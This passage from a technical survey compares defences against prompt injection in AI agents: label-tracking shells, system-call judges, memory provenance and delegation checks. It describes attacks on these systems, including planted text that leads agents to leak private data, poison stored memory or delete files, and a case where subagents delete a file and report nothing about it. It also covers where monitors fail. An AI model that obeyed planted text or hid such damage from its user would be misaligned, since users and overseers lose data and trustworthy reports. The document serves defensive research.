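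The approval process also differs between files and the network. For files, Flowsh waits until the command has finished, then prompts the user once to approve all its changes, listing the protected files. The user can't approve only some of the changes, because that could leave the project in an inconsistent state. For example, if the command wrote a comparison and also changed a Git hook, Flowsh discards both when the user refuses.

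When the proxy blocks a request, it returns an error and lets the command continue. Flowsh then gives the agent an identifier, which the agent can attach to its next command to request access. Approval lets data with that label go to that server only while that command runs.

### How often Flowsh asks for approval

Kim and colleagues wrote 17 knowledge tasks, such as scheduling a meeting from emails, fixing a reported bug or checking the references in a private paper. The agent worked with simulated email, calendar, chat and GitHub services. Eleven tasks involved untrusted data, and the researchers made 19 attack cases from these. The planted text was meant to make the agent change a protected file in eleven cases and send out private data in eight. The researchers also used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks without attacks. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and attempted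 each task three times.

The comparison included three sandboxes and a simple label system that treated all shell output as untrusted and private. The lax sandbox allowed everything, the standard one copied limits from Claude Code, and the strict one blocked all file writes and allowed network access only to sites that distribute software packages.

In the first round of tests, each defence asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. These are the results on tasks without attacks:

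| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Simple labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

On the knowledge tasks, Flowsh needed about a sixth as many approvals as the lax sandbox and completed 8 percentage points fewer tasks. All 52 approvals on completed tasks came from tasks that involved both untrusted and private data. The agent completed all of the other 24 runs without asking for approval.

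Claude Code users would probably see a smaller reduction than these figures show. In the tests, the lax sandbox required approval for every shell command, even one that only listed a folder. Claude Code's Manual mode runs many read-only commands without approval, and auto mode requires approval far less often.

The Terminal-Bench result also depends on the labels chosen. Kim and colleagues labelled all the task files trusted and public and the package sites trusted, so few commands were likely to trigger a check. Of the 181 runs that Flowsh completed, 152 needed no approval.

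Flowsh completed 26 fewer Terminal-Bench runs than the lax sandbox, in large part because it stops every program when the command that started it ends. Twenty-one of its failures happened because the task needed a program, such as a server, to keep running in the background. This seriously limits Flowsh for web developers, who often leave a server running while they edit code.

The six failures on knowledge tasks had a different cause. In each, the agent skipped a step the task required, such as opening a link in an untrusted bug report. The labels may have made the model more cautious than the policy required.

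In a test of simple commands, Flowsh took 412 to 982 milliseconds per shell call, while the lax sandbox took 61 to 78. Flowsh spent most of the extra time working out what each command had read and looking up the labels. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens, partly because the agent needed instructions about labels and made more calls to the model. Many users would probably accept this delay for a task that takes a minute or two, but an agent that runs hundreds of short commands would lose several minutes.

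### When nobody can approve

In the second round, nobody approved anything, and Flowsh blocked whatever its policy didn't allow. As a worst case, the researchers also gave the attacker full control of what the model wrote after planted text reached it.

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Successful attacks | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 51 of 51 | 77.9% |
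| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 3 of 39 | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 of 39 | 2.2% |
| Simple labels | 35.3% | 0 of 32 | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0 of 40 | 61.8% |

The number of attacks varies because the researchers counted only runs in which the planted text reached a model.

Flowsh's result of zero successful attacks is better evidence than the same result in the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code, because the model in the Flowsh test did not resist the attacks. In the Trajectory Labs test, the models themselves resisted almost every attack.

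The result covers a narrow range of harm, though. The 40 runs repeat 19 cases, and all of them aim at one of the two effects the policies were meant to prevent. Like Claude Code and Codex, Flowsh would still let an injection put a mistake in the project's code, because the working folder accepts untrusted data.

The missing approver affected only one type of knowledge task:

| Data the task needs | Runs completed with an approver | Runs completed without one |
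|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and private | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and private | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

Tasks in the last row often require the agent to use outside information in private work and then contact someone or look something up. In 18 of the 21 failures without an approver, Flowsh had blocked a network request or a call to an external service. A better model would probably still fail most of these runs, because the policy forbids a step the task requires. An office assistant that reads customers' emails alongside company documents would routinely have this problem.

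### The ideal approver

In the tests with approvals, software simulated an ideal approver, refusing every action that the planted text had influenced and approving everything else. With this approver, no attack succeeded against any of the defences, including the lax sandbox. This result does not show whether real people would stop the attacks.

In this round, a person would have had to read fewer requests with Flowsh than with the lax sandbox before reaching the dangerous one. Flowsh made 1.2 approval requests on average before the approver stopped an attack, compared with 4.1 for the lax sandbox. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack. Reaching the dangerous request early should help, because Anthropic has reported that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

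But it may not help enough. If Flowsh's users did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, most of the attacks it flagged would go ahead. Flowsh gives users more useful information than a command's text, such as the protected files that the command would change or the server that would receive private data. Kim and colleagues say they haven't tested whether this information improves decisions by people or by models that approve actions.

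### Labels that are too strict or too generous

Flowsh often treats data as more sensitive than it is. It counts a file as read when a program opens it, even if the program never reads the contents. An agent that searches every file in a large folder for one word may open a private file that doesn't contain the word, and Flowsh then treats the whole command as private.

Flowsh also gives every output the join of the labels on all the command's inputs. Suppose a command saves the public wiki page to disk and then opens the private design file. Flowsh labels files only after the command finishes, so it labels the saved page private even though the command saved it before opening the design file. The agent can avoid this by downloading the page in one command and opening the design file in the next, but that depends on the model splitting the work this way.

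Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe Tether, a more precise system from Google DeepMind. It tries to work out from a command's behaviour where each file's data went. In their example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report to a public site. After the agent copies a private inventory over the report, Tether refuses the same upload command because the file's label has changed. The agent can still copy and upload public files, since copying the inventory doesn't make the agent's own context private.

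Searches remain a problem even with more precise tracking. Tether wrongly interrupted 4.7% of harmless runs in its tests, and some of those errors came from searches that opened every file. A system that observes only a program's requests to the operating system can't detect whether the program used what it read. Sistla and colleagues left background programs and database queries out of their main results because Tether doesn't yet track data through them.

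Websites cause a different problem because Flowsh gives each one a single label. GitHub hosts a company's code as well as bug reports from anyone with an account. If a developer labels GitHub untrusted, downloading the company's code makes the agent's command untrusted. If the developer labels it trusted, a stranger's bug report becomes trusted too. Kim and colleagues suggest using the web address, response content or login details to assign more precise labels, but Flowsh doesn't do so yet.

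The test configuration also trusted sites that distribute software packages, although strangers can publish on many of them. In the comparison-program example, Flowsh would still ask for approval, because the agent had read the untrusted paper. But if the agent chose a malicious package by mistake, without reading anything untrusted, the command would remain trusted. The package could then change protected files and send private data out without approval.

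Removing the exception that lets trusted commands send private data would close part of this gap and protect against the model's own mistakes, but Kim and colleagues expect it to require more approvals. More fundamentally, someone has to choose the labels. The researchers set them separately for each knowledge task, and most real projects have no such labels. Like FIDES, Flowsh treats a stranger's text as trusted if somebody has copied it into a project labelled trusted.

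### AgentBouncer: a model that judges system calls

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) also checks what programs actually do, but it uses a language model's judgement instead of labels. It intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. The operating system waits for AgentBouncer's decision before carrying out an intercepted request. A network proxy also gives it the address and contents of web requests.

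The judging model receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's explanation of the call and the operation that needs a decision. It assesses whether the operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It must refuse anything unsafe, and the less necessary an operation seems, the more certain the model must be that it is safe. An agent may therefore edit the shell's start-up file if the user asked to change the shell's settings, but not while updating a README. Flowsh would base the same decision on what the command had read.

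An average task without an attack required 28,167 decisions, so asking a model about every system call would be far too slow. A fixed list of permitted operations settled 96.69% of them, and AgentBouncer reused earlier decisions for nearly all the rest, leaving the model only 7.8 per task. Even so, AgentBouncer added $0.0036 in model fees and 47 seconds to an average task, which otherwise took about a minute.

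Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks hidden in prompts, tools, scripts and software projects, while an agent tried to fix real bugs. Attacks succeeded 99.41% of the time without a defence and 10.59% with AgentBouncer. Without attacks, the agent fixed 72.94% of the bugs with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it, but with only 85 tasks, that difference means little. When the researchers removed the model and refused everything outside the fixed list, no attack succeeded, but the agent fixed only 8.24% of the bugs.

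Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of a step that didn't look clearly harmful, such as reading a sensitive file. The model also doesn't receive the content a program writes to a file, which made it hard to distinguish a harmless edit to the start-up file from a malicious one. In two cases, AgentBouncer applied an earlier decision too broadly. In one of them, it approved a harmless read and then extended the permission to a whole system folder.

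Planted text can also influence the judge. AgentBouncer withholds tool results from the judge, as Claude Code's classifier does, but an injection can still affect the task description, the tool call or the agent's explanation. Attacks that put instructions in the task description succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for other attacks. Joos and Pradel attribute most of these successes to actions that weren't clearly harmful in themselves.

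AgentBouncer also keeps no labels. It often allowed a program to read a configuration file because reading it seemed harmless, and then refused to let it send the contents to an unfamiliar server. The refusal depended on the model recognising the request as suspicious. Flowsh would block such a request from an untrusted command because the command had read a private file, whatever the request looked like.

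Flowsh has the opposite weakness when a harmful program is labeled as trusted. One tool in the AgentBouncer tests checked a code change as advertised but also tried to delete a system file containing password data. AgentBouncer refused the deletion because it was unrelated to the task. Under the policies used in the Flowsh tests, a trusted command could delete that file without approval if the user's account had permission.

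## Stored memory: experiments on keeping the origin of a note

Kim and colleagues keep a label with each file, so the label carries over to later sessions. Many agents also have a long-term memory made of short notes. These are harder to label because a model usually rewrites what it has read before the harness saves the note. If the harness keeps no separate record of where the content came from, a stranger's claim retrieved weeks later can look like something the user said.

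### How a note comes back

In a typical memory system, the model writes notes on details it predicts will be needed again. The harness saves the notes, and from time to time a model merges those on the same subject. In a later session, the harness searches for notes related to the user's new request and adds them to the context.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for attacks through memory. The attacker changes only what the agent reads in an earlier session. The user's requests and all later tool results stay genuine, so any later harm has to come through the memory.

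*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. An agent reads the page during research and saves a summary in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, the harness retrieves the note, and the agent sends the list. A filter on the fetch tool can't help at that point because the agent isn't fetching anything.

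When models rewrite outside content as notes, they very often drop its origin. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models write notes without asking them to track sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, at least 95.8% of each model's notes presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones might do better.

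An agent without a memory feature can have the same problem in a long session, when the harness replaces older messages with a summary. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that this is harder to control. A memory system selects what to save, so designers can add a check at that step, but a summariser has to process the whole conversation.

### Three ways to lose an origin

Louck's system, TMA-NM, limits how an agent may use a note according to the channel the note's content came through. A note from the user or a trusted tool can support a consequential action, such as a payment. A note that the agent wrote from its own reasoning can inform an answer. A note from outside content can't support an action, though the agent may still show it to the user along with its source. The harness records the origin when it saves the note and ignores the wording, so putting the words "bank-confirmed"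 on a web page doesn't change how the agent may use a note from that page.

An agent most often loses the origin of information when it writes its own summary. Louck's rule gives a note the lowest trust level of any of its sources, however harmless the new text looks. This applies Denning's join when the note is saved. Xu and colleagues independently reach nearly the same rule, but apply it to each claim in a note instead of the whole note. A fact the user confirmed can keep its trust level even if the same note mentions something from a web page. If the record of a source is missing, their system fails closed by assigning the lowest trust level.

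The origin of a stranger's text can also be lost when a trusted tool returns it. Louck's harness trusts a tool's result only if the tool is on an approved list and everything the agent passed into the call was trusted. This rule catches a stranger's text when the agent passes it to the tool. But if the agent searches a bug tracker using the user's words, the inputs are all trusted, even though a stranger may have written the bug reports that come back. Whoever maintains the list therefore has to know to leave the bug tracker off it.

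An attacker can make a false claim look confirmed by planting it in several places, so Louck's harness ignores agreement between untrusted notes. A value from outside can drive an action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that action. For a supplier's new account number, the two sources might be a company register and the bank. Sources don't count as independent if the same organisation runs both or if they draw on the same data. Each user approval works once, for one tool, value and amount.

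### What the proofs cover

Louck checked these rules with TLC, a program that examines every state a small model of a system can reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a requirement for two confirming sources. When permission depended on a note's wording, or on a record of its sources that rewriting could break, TLC found a sequence of steps in which untrusted content led to an action. It found another when Louck stopped the harness from recording origins as it saved notes. With all the rules in place, none of the 3,270 reachable states violated the security property.

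A real memory holds far more than three notes, so Louck also defined an invariant, a condition that includes the security property and should hold after every step. TLC confirmed that no single step breaks it, even from states the system could never reach. Louck then argued by hand that none of these steps depends on the number of notes or sessions. Louck acknowledges that extending the result to memories of any size rests partly on this argument, which no computer has checked.

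All of this assumes that the harness identifies each channel correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the harness will label the attacker's text as trusted. Louck presents the two-source rule as a limit on the damage. In a stress test, attacks never succeeded with a single compromised source, but they succeeded in 67% of runs with two independent ones. But the rule applies only to values that arrive as untrusted, so under Louck's published procedure, a value straight from a trusted tool can drive an action without a second source.

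### The test results and a disputed baseline

Louck compared five approaches on eight models, most of them from 2025. These are the pooled results:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded after the origin was lost | Legitimate actions allowed when trusted sources confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring how trustworthy the text looks | 0% | 68% | 100% |
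| Tracking which notes came from which | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Capability-based, in the style of CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each zero for TMA-NM comes from 192 attempts at one type of attack, so the true rate could be as high as 2%. Louck also connected the system to Mem0, a memory product that rewrites notes as it saves them. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without a defence and in none with TMA-NM, which kept the notes' origins in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't change.

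The result in the capability-based row is disputed. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reply in *PerMIT* that the version Louck tested treated everything retrieved from memory as trusted, so its failure doesn't show that every CaMeL or FIDES deployment would fail. Louck confirms this assumption in an appendix and describes it as the best case for such a system. The numbers fit this reading, since a system that trusts all its notes behaves exactly like one with no defence.

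The objection is strongest for FIDES, where a note keeps the label of the conversation that produced it, as long as the harness stores that label between sessions. With CaMeL, a developer would have to add a way to save labels with the notes. Louck's result is better read as a warning about deployments that don't save labels with notes.

*From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison, using a benchmark that spreads planted text over several steps, files and memories. With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded at 95.5% of steps without a defence and 74.3% with an adaptation of CaMeL. Tan and colleagues' own system, DASGuard, checks where instruction-like text came from before the harness saves it to a sensitive file, and reduced the rate to 15.8%. When they removed its source labels but kept its other checks, the rate rose to 92.7%, which shows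 how much DASGuard depends on the labels. DASGuard also raised false alarms on 13% of harmless steps. The comparison doesn't settle the argument about CaMeL, because it tested another adaptation.

### A false claim that passes through a trusted tool

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested how much depends on whether an origin label survives a trusted tool. Singh's memory system Nous stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. Each new statement gets a reliability *r* between 0 and 1, and confident wording can't raise *r* above the rank of the channel the statement came through.

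With two possible values, a statement multiplies the odds in favour of its value by

*r* / (1 − *r*)

At a rank of 0.2 the factor is 0.25, so each repetition of a false claim lowers the odds the memory assigns to it. At 0.5 a statement has no effect. At 0.6 the factor is 1.5, and fifty repetitions multiply the odds by more than 600 million. A modest rise in rank can therefore raise the odds of a false claim more than any number of repetitions at a rank of 0.5 or below.

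In the simulation, four trusted statements established a fact, and an attacker then added up to fifty false ones through a channel ranked 0.2. No attack succeeded in 400 trials for each number of false statements. A memory that kept the newest value was wrong every time, and one that chose the majority value was wrong every time once there were ten or more false statements.

Singh then sent the false claims through a trusted tool. Attack success returned to 100% when the claims took on the tool's rank, but fell to 0% when they kept the rank of their original source.

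That 0% shows what correct labels would achieve, but not that Nous can produce them. Singh says that the defence requires taint tracking through every trusted intermediary, and that the paper describes this tracking but does not implement it. The test also assigned the channel ranks in advance. A small demonstration with a coding assistant using a single repository gave the same pattern. Louck's rule for tool results would supply part of the missing tracking, but only where the harness can tell that untrusted text went into the tool.

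### Screening notes as the harness saves them

A harness can also scan each note for signs of an attack before saving it. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests this on Aegis, the author's own open-source memory system. Aegis checks a note's format, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies rules for recognising injections, and can then ask a language model to classify the text.

The full version of the screening caught 83.2% of 250 ordinary indirect injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. The check for secrets alone caught 155 of the injections, because they contained text that looked like passwords or keys.

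Karunanidhi then had a model write 360 false memories, three for each of 120 questions the agent would later answer. The false memories made up about 1.2% of the memory. The screening blocked none of them, and the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

One question was how many playlists a user had. The correct answer was 20, and the false memory was an ordinary exchange in which the assistant gave the number as 15. A detector built to find instructions or attempts to change the agent's role would miss this note because it contained neither. To reject it, the scanner would have needed the correct number, and an agent that already had that number wouldn't need the memory. This reasoning applies to any scanner that has only the note's text, not just to one product.

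Other tests support the same conclusion. Louck had models score notes for maliciousness and tried different thresholds for blocking them. The only threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. The strictest threshold that allowed every legitimate action let 25.9% of the attacks through.

Recording origins shows that the playlist note came from an untrusted channel, but it doesn't reveal that the note is false either. Louck's rules would keep such a note from triggering a payment, but the agent could still repeat the wrong number to the user. Louck's guarantee doesn't cover influence on answers.

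### PerMIT: approving exact values

PerMIT goes further by keeping untrusted notes away from the main model, which chooses the actions. Like CaMeL, it uses a quarantined model to search the untrusted part of the memory, and gives the main model only a placeholder for the result. It treats all tool results as untrusted, so it doesn't depend on a correct list of trusted tools.

When the main model tries to read a note or use it in a tool call, PerMIT opens an approval screen that shows the exact text, its source and the user's original request. A person or another model can approve or reject the request. Approval creates a trusted copy of the text, and the original stays untrusted.

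Jiang and colleagues proved two properties. First, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is something the user either typed or approved in exactly that form for that tool. Second, if two runs differ only in their untrusted content, and the approval screens and decisions are the same in both, the main model also behaves the same. Hidden notes can therefore influence it only through the approval screens and decisions. Lean has checked both proofs for runs of any length, but only for the core of the single-user system. Jiang and colleagues also designed a way for users to share approved notes, but Lean hasn't checked the proofs for that part.

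PerMIT was tested with four models on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which planted notes stay inactive until a later session. No attack succeeded when a language model made the approval decisions. Even when the system accepted every request, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time, compared with up to 80% for an undefended memory that retrieves notes by search. This suggests that isolating the notes provides much of the protection.

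PerMIT's approvals last longer than Louck's. Once a user has approved an account number for the payment tool, the agent can reuse it with that tool without asking, even for a different amount or purpose. The user is interrupted less often, but a value approved for one payment may be wrong for the next.

### When the outside source is right

Suppliers sometimes change their bank accounts, and they often announce it by email. A memory that ranks outside sources low also ranks these corrections low. In Singh's tests, sending true corrections through a channel ranked 0.3 reduced accuracy from 100% to an average of 54%, and to 21% where there were many conflicting statements.

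Karunanidhi found a similar cost when Aegis used trust to decide which notes to retrieve. Aegis adds a weighted trust score to a weighted measure of how closely a note matches the question. With a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, an untrusted note could still beat an ordinary trusted one if its similarity was higher by more than

0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175

where 0.7 is the difference between their trust scores. The false notes, worded like the questions, had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the required advantage to 0.544, and accuracy under attack rose from 31.7% to 47.5%. But when the genuine evidence came through an untrusted channel and nobody was attacking, the new weights reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can be untrusted instead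 of lowering its score, but hasn't built this.

Asking the user preserves more of these corrections. Louck's 100% for legitimate actions covers only those that trusted sources had confirmed, and the rest needed the user's approval. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the downside with six current models in a simulated back office. Each model handled 150 planted items over five runs of 60 sessions. Either the model could see the labels but didn't have to follow them, or the harness enforced them.

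| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests completed correctly without involving the user, no attacker: undefended → enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% → 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% → 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% → 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% → 86% |
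| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% → 86% |

For four of the models, showing the labels was nearly enough, but a developer can't assume that the next model will respond to them the same way. The planted texts were also simple and weren't adapted to the defence.

The 86% is acceptable for a back office that moves money. Most of the remaining requests needed one exchange with the user, after which the harness stored the detail as coming from the user. In 1% to 7% of requests, depending on the model, the right detail had been lost from memory or was never there, partly because untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions.

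Showing labels without enforcing them lowered the performance of some models more than enforcement did. The share of tasks Gemini completed without involving the user fell to 70%. The harness merged the user's answers with older untrusted notes and gave the merged notes the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date. When those notes expired, the model had to ask the user again. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted notes with untrusted ones.

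The system in *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each note by the sources that support it, so that one web excerpt doesn't restrict a whole session's notes. But if it misidentifies those sources, it can give a note too much trust.

Enforcement also depends on the person who answers the prompts. The simulated user approved one in ten bad prompts, and those approvals accounted for all of Llama's 5% attack success rate. When the user approved half of the bad prompts, which is still more careful than Anthropic's paid testers were, the rate rose to 15%.

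## Subagents: checks when work is handed out and when it comes back

A subagent's report can lose the origin of its information within minutes, because the agent that asked for it reads another model's account of a web page instead of the page. The same loss may take several weeks for a note in long-term memory. The origin of a task can also be lost, since a task that the main agent thought up looks like a user request inside the subagent. Claude Code runs one check when the task is handed out and another when the report comes back. DelegateGuard, a research system from October 2026, limits what the subagent may do in between.

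### What comes back and what doesn't

A subagent in Claude Code normally starts without the main conversation. According to Anthropic, the main agent gives it a written task and gets back only its final message. The pages, logs and tool calls in between stay in the subagent's context, which saves space in the main agent's context. The exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the whole conversation, including any untrusted text the main agent has already read.

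In the wiki example, a subagent could report a planted instruction as one of the upgrade steps, and the report would not go through the fetch filter. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that injections carried by messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a test system of six agents.

A subagent's report can also be accurate but omit damage the subagent caused. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for Python advice from a local page that contained an instruction to delete a file. One subagent summarised the page, a second verified the summary, and both carried out the planted deletion. The second correctly confirmed the page's title, headings and nine topics, and the main agent accepted both reports. The user received a good summary that didn't mention the deleted file.

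To catch this, someone would have had to look at what the subagents did. Any filter on the reports' text would have missed it, because nothing in the text was wrong.

### Refusing a task before it starts

In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier reviews the task description before a subagent starts and can block the delegation. Anthropic puts a check here because the classifier relies on the user's messages, and inside the subagent the main agent's instruction replaces them.

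Suppose a user asks an agent to upgrade a library, but a planted README leads it to delegate a different task to a subagent: uploading the project's settings to an outside address. To a classifier watching only the subagent, the upload would look like the user's request. If the classifier checks the task at the moment of delegation, it still has the user's real request and can compare the two.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode blocks some ways around this check. It suspends any rule that lets subagents start without review, and it ignores a permission mode set in the subagent's own definition. The subagent's actions then go through the same tiers as the main agent's. The classifier also reviews messages between agents. A subagent treats later messages from the agent that launched it as ordinary directions, so without this review the main agent could start a harmless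 task and change it afterwards.

Vague tasks are probably harder to judge. "Follow the upgrade notes" fits the user's request well, but the subagent will carry out whatever steps the notes contain, and the check at delegation can't assess those steps because nobody has read them yet.

### Warning about a report

The second check covers subagents that started with a harmless task but encountered a prompt injection while working on it. As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier reviews the subagent's full action history before the main agent gets the result. In the Python example, that history would have contained two deletions that the user never requested.

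The classifier now also reviews the final report. A drawback is that the report is the kind of agent-written prose that Claude Code otherwise withholds from the classifier, and an injection may have shaped it.

If the classifier flags the work or the report, Claude Code puts a security warning at the top and delivers the report in full. The main agent therefore still reads the suspicious text, and has to decide whether to ignore the warning, check the work, repeat it or tell the user. Discarding the report would give better protection, but a false alarm could then waste an hour of good work, which is probably why Anthropic chose a warning. A warning also comes too late to save a deleted file, though it might prompt the main agent to mention the deletion.

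Claude Code blocks an action if the server that reviews actions gives no verdict on it. The return check fails open instead. Anthropic says that if the classifier is unavailable to review a finished subagent, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

Claude Code also runs a much simpler scan on every report. According to Anthropic, it searches for patterns such as text that imitates the harness's own messages or mentions settings that switch off permission checks. The scan adds a backslash to imitated messages so that they read as ordinary text and, for some patterns, adds a line at the top of the report. It removes nothing and doesn't check whether the content is malicious. In a separate header, Claude Code tells the main agent that any instructions or claims of approval in the report come from the subagent and carry no authority from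 the user.

The main agent may still act on a bad report. The classifier would then check most risky actions, but not edits to project files, so a harmful change the report recommends could reach the project's code.

None of the tests Anthropic published in March or August measures the handoff checks separately, so it is hard to say how well they work.

### DelegateGuard: permission for one purpose

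By default, a Claude Code subagent gets most of the main agent's tools, though a user can limit it to specific ones. Anthropic says that if a user approves a background subagent's request for the rest of the session, the approval also applies to the main conversation.

In *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), permission can only shrink as one agent passes work to another. A trusted program called an adapter turns the user's request into a grant. The grant names the agent that holds it and states a purpose, the labels of the data the agent may move, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may use. The grant also sets how many further levels of delegation it allows.

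One of their examples is a user who asks for a summary of a confidential contract. The main agent hands the formatting to a subagent:

| Part of the grant | Main agent | Formatting subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the contract summary |
| Data | Confidential contract text | Confidential contract text |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
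| Destinations | The user, internal systems | The user |

The main agent must request the subagent's grant. DelegateGuard issues it only if the subagent's purpose falls within the main agent's, the main agent's grant covers all the requested data, operations and destinations, and the subagent's remaining delegation depth is smaller than the main agent's. A request that adds an outside address fails before the subagent has read anything.

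When the subagent later tries to move data, DelegateGuard makes a second set of checks. The subagent must hold the grant it is using, and the action must fit the grant's purpose, data, operations and destinations. That grant and every grant above it must still be active. If the user cancels the summary, the formatter also loses its permission, even if it was queued and starts later.

Suppose the contract contains a planted clause telling the formatter to send the restrictive terms to an outside web address. The model may well try, since DelegateGuard doesn't make it less likely to follow planted instructions. But the address isn't on the grant, so the data isn't sent. The summary can still go to the user.

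*Language-Based Agent Control* enforces a similar rule through a programming language. An agent's program starts a subagent with a function call, which can give the subagent a stricter policy than its parent's, but the type checker rejects the program if the policy would be looser.

All of this depends on the first grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient outside address to it, 30 of 45 scripted attacks went through, compared with none under the correct grant. The monitor was working correctly but enforcing a bad policy. Most other mistakes they tried either made no difference or blocked legitimate work, which someone would notice.

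### Ninety runs with a small model

The most realistic test used five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling, summarising a contract, reviewing code and writing customer notes. Tran-Truong and colleagues ran each workflow with every combination of three agent arrangements and three injection routes (a tool's output, shared memory and a message from another agent), for a total of 45 runs with an attack, plus 45 without. The agents wrote free-form messages to each other. After a refusal, they were told about it and could try once more.

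Across the 90 runs, the model proposed 102 unsafe actions. Data would have leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs if every proposal had gone ahead, but it leaked in only 9 with DelegateGuard. All 45 runs without an attack finished their task, and DelegateGuard blocked no legitimate actions. In one email run, the model proposed the same forbidden transfer again after a refusal, and DelegateGuard refused it again.

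The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024 that follows planted instructions very readily. The 38 is therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would try to leak data. The reduction is more informative, because DelegateGuard's decision doesn't depend on why the model proposed an action. In a supporting check with four open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, leak rates were 11% to 20%, and every harmless task was again completed. Tran-Truong and colleagues leave the most capable models for later work.

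In a separate set of runs with scripted agents, a simpler defence, a fixed list of permitted destinations, cut the leak rate from 73% to 20%, the same as DelegateGuard. But DelegateGuard also blocked the subagent's action in ten other cases where the fixed list allowed it. In five, the subagent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

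Larger tests of related systems give mixed evidence on whether defended agents can still complete their tasks. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also allows permissions only to narrow on delegation. With GPT-5.4, none of the attacks in two standard benchmarks succeeded, and across all tests the task completion rate under attack stayed within about 4 percentage points of the rate for undefended agents. But both benchmarks use single agents, so they test the permission checks and not the delegation. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also checks each request against the agent's earlier actions, to catch harmful combinations of permitted steps. On AgentDojo, its task completion rate was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in the other. DelegateGuard's perfect completion rate is probably partly due to its short, tidy workflows, each with one legitimate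 destination.

### Why the code reviews leaked

All nine remaining leaks came from code review, one of the benchmark's five workflows. Every attacked code review run leaked, and none of the other 36 attacked runs did. The 20% therefore reflects the share of workflows that had a public output more than a general failure rate.

In this workflow, the agent reviews code with an undisclosed security flaw and posts a comment in the repository, where outsiders can read it. To do its job, the agent needs a grant that allows comments and covers the confidential data it works with. An injection can then get the agent to put the details of the flaw in the comment, and the grant allows the purpose, operation, data label and destination.

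Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this problem comes from what the monitor checks, not from a fault in their code. It affects any monitor that decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but ignores a message's content and length. If such a monitor permits one harmless comment to a place outsiders can read, it also permits a comment that has the same attributes but contains a secret.

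When they treated every legitimate destination as internal, the leaks fell to zero. They also tried a monitor that searched outgoing text for a known secret. It stopped every leak in a test of 26 attacks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages, because those messages were meant to carry confidential data to the user or an internal system. They conclude that public outputs need a content check as well as the grant.

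### Carrying the label back with the report

FIDES suggests a simpler approach, in which the report keeps the labels of everything the subagent read. The report on the wiki page would be labeled untrusted however the subagent worded it, and reading it would restrict what the main agent could do even if the report was honest.

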